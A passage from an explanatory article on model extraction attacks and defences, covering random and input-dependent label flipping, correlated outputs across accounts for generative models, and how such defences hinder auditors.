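|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.06 | 38 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.236 | about 120 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.412 | about 1,100 |

If the owner flips 20% of the labels to hinder copying, the thief needs about three times as many queries, while an honest user gets a wrong answer one time in five. The thief can average out the errors over many queries, which isn't possible for a user asking about a single loan applicant.

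The evidence supports this view. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that extracting most linear classifiers took $0.09 worth of queries without a defence and $3.65 when the owner flipped labels at random. The defence made extraction about 40 times as expensive, but it was still cheap.

#### Wrong answers in chosen places

An owner can also vary the flip rate with the input. If ρ(z) is the rate at input z, the expected error becomes

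E[ρ(z)] + E[ (1 − 2ρ(z)) × 1(copy and original disagree at z) ]

where the last factor is 1 if they disagree and 0 otherwise. The first term is the same for every copy. The second is a fidelity error in which each input has a weight of 1 − 2ρ(z), so the flips act like a change in the query distribution.

Flipping labels at different rates in different regions can change the best copy when H_C lacks the original. Under uniform queries, the one-sided rules "always negative" and "x at most 0.6" tied for the toy classifier. If the owner flips a quarter of the labels below 0.3, mistakes there count half as much, and "x at most 0.6" becomes the better copy. If H_C contains a perfect copy, it remains a best one as long as every flip rate is below one half.

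Where the rate is above one half, the weight is negative and training favours a copy that is wrong there. Diao and colleagues cite a 2020 defence based on a similar idea, which gives incorrect predictions for inputs unlike normal ones. It can make a copy trained on uniform queries inaccurate, but a patient with a rare combination of symptoms could also receive a deliberately wrong answer.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested an input-dependent defence that worked against learners who choose their queries adaptively, but not against an ordinary learner that trains on a fixed sample. They conclude that an owner may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction. The risk formula supports this conclusion. If the owner answers all normal queries correctly, a thief who sends normal queries gets a clean training set for exactly those inputs. The remaining obstacles are the number of queries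 and the difficulty of training.

#### Defences for models that answer at random

The owner of a generative model, which produces text or images, has another option because the model's answers vary randomly. Diao and colleagues keep the quality of each answer the same but link the randomness across accounts. In the simplest version, which has no prompts, every account receives the same first output, the same second output, and so on. A user with one account notices no difference, but a thief who makes T queries from each of K accounts gets only T different outputs instead of KT. The bound on the gap between training and true error then shrinks like 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT), so with 50 accounts the bound is about seven times as large.

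The full version links the answers to similar prompts, and models trained on the collected answers did worse in tests on images, mathematics and code. The method doesn't work for a classifier with fixed labels, because its answers have no randomness to link. Two accounts that send different inputs to such a classifier always get separate facts about its boundary.

#### The cost to auditors

Most of these defences also obstruct people who query a model to check it. A detector could easily flag an auditor's many queries, some of them deliberately unrealistic, as an attack. Random flips mean that an auditor, like a thief, needs more queries.

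The restricted answers that Ajarra and Basu propose are an attempt at a compromise. If a model approves everyone or rejects everyone, the difference between its decisions for any two people is zero. The auditor can therefore establish that the model doesn't treat the groups differently without learning whether it approves or rejects everyone. But the auditor can't check anything else about the model this way, such as whether it approves people who can't repay.
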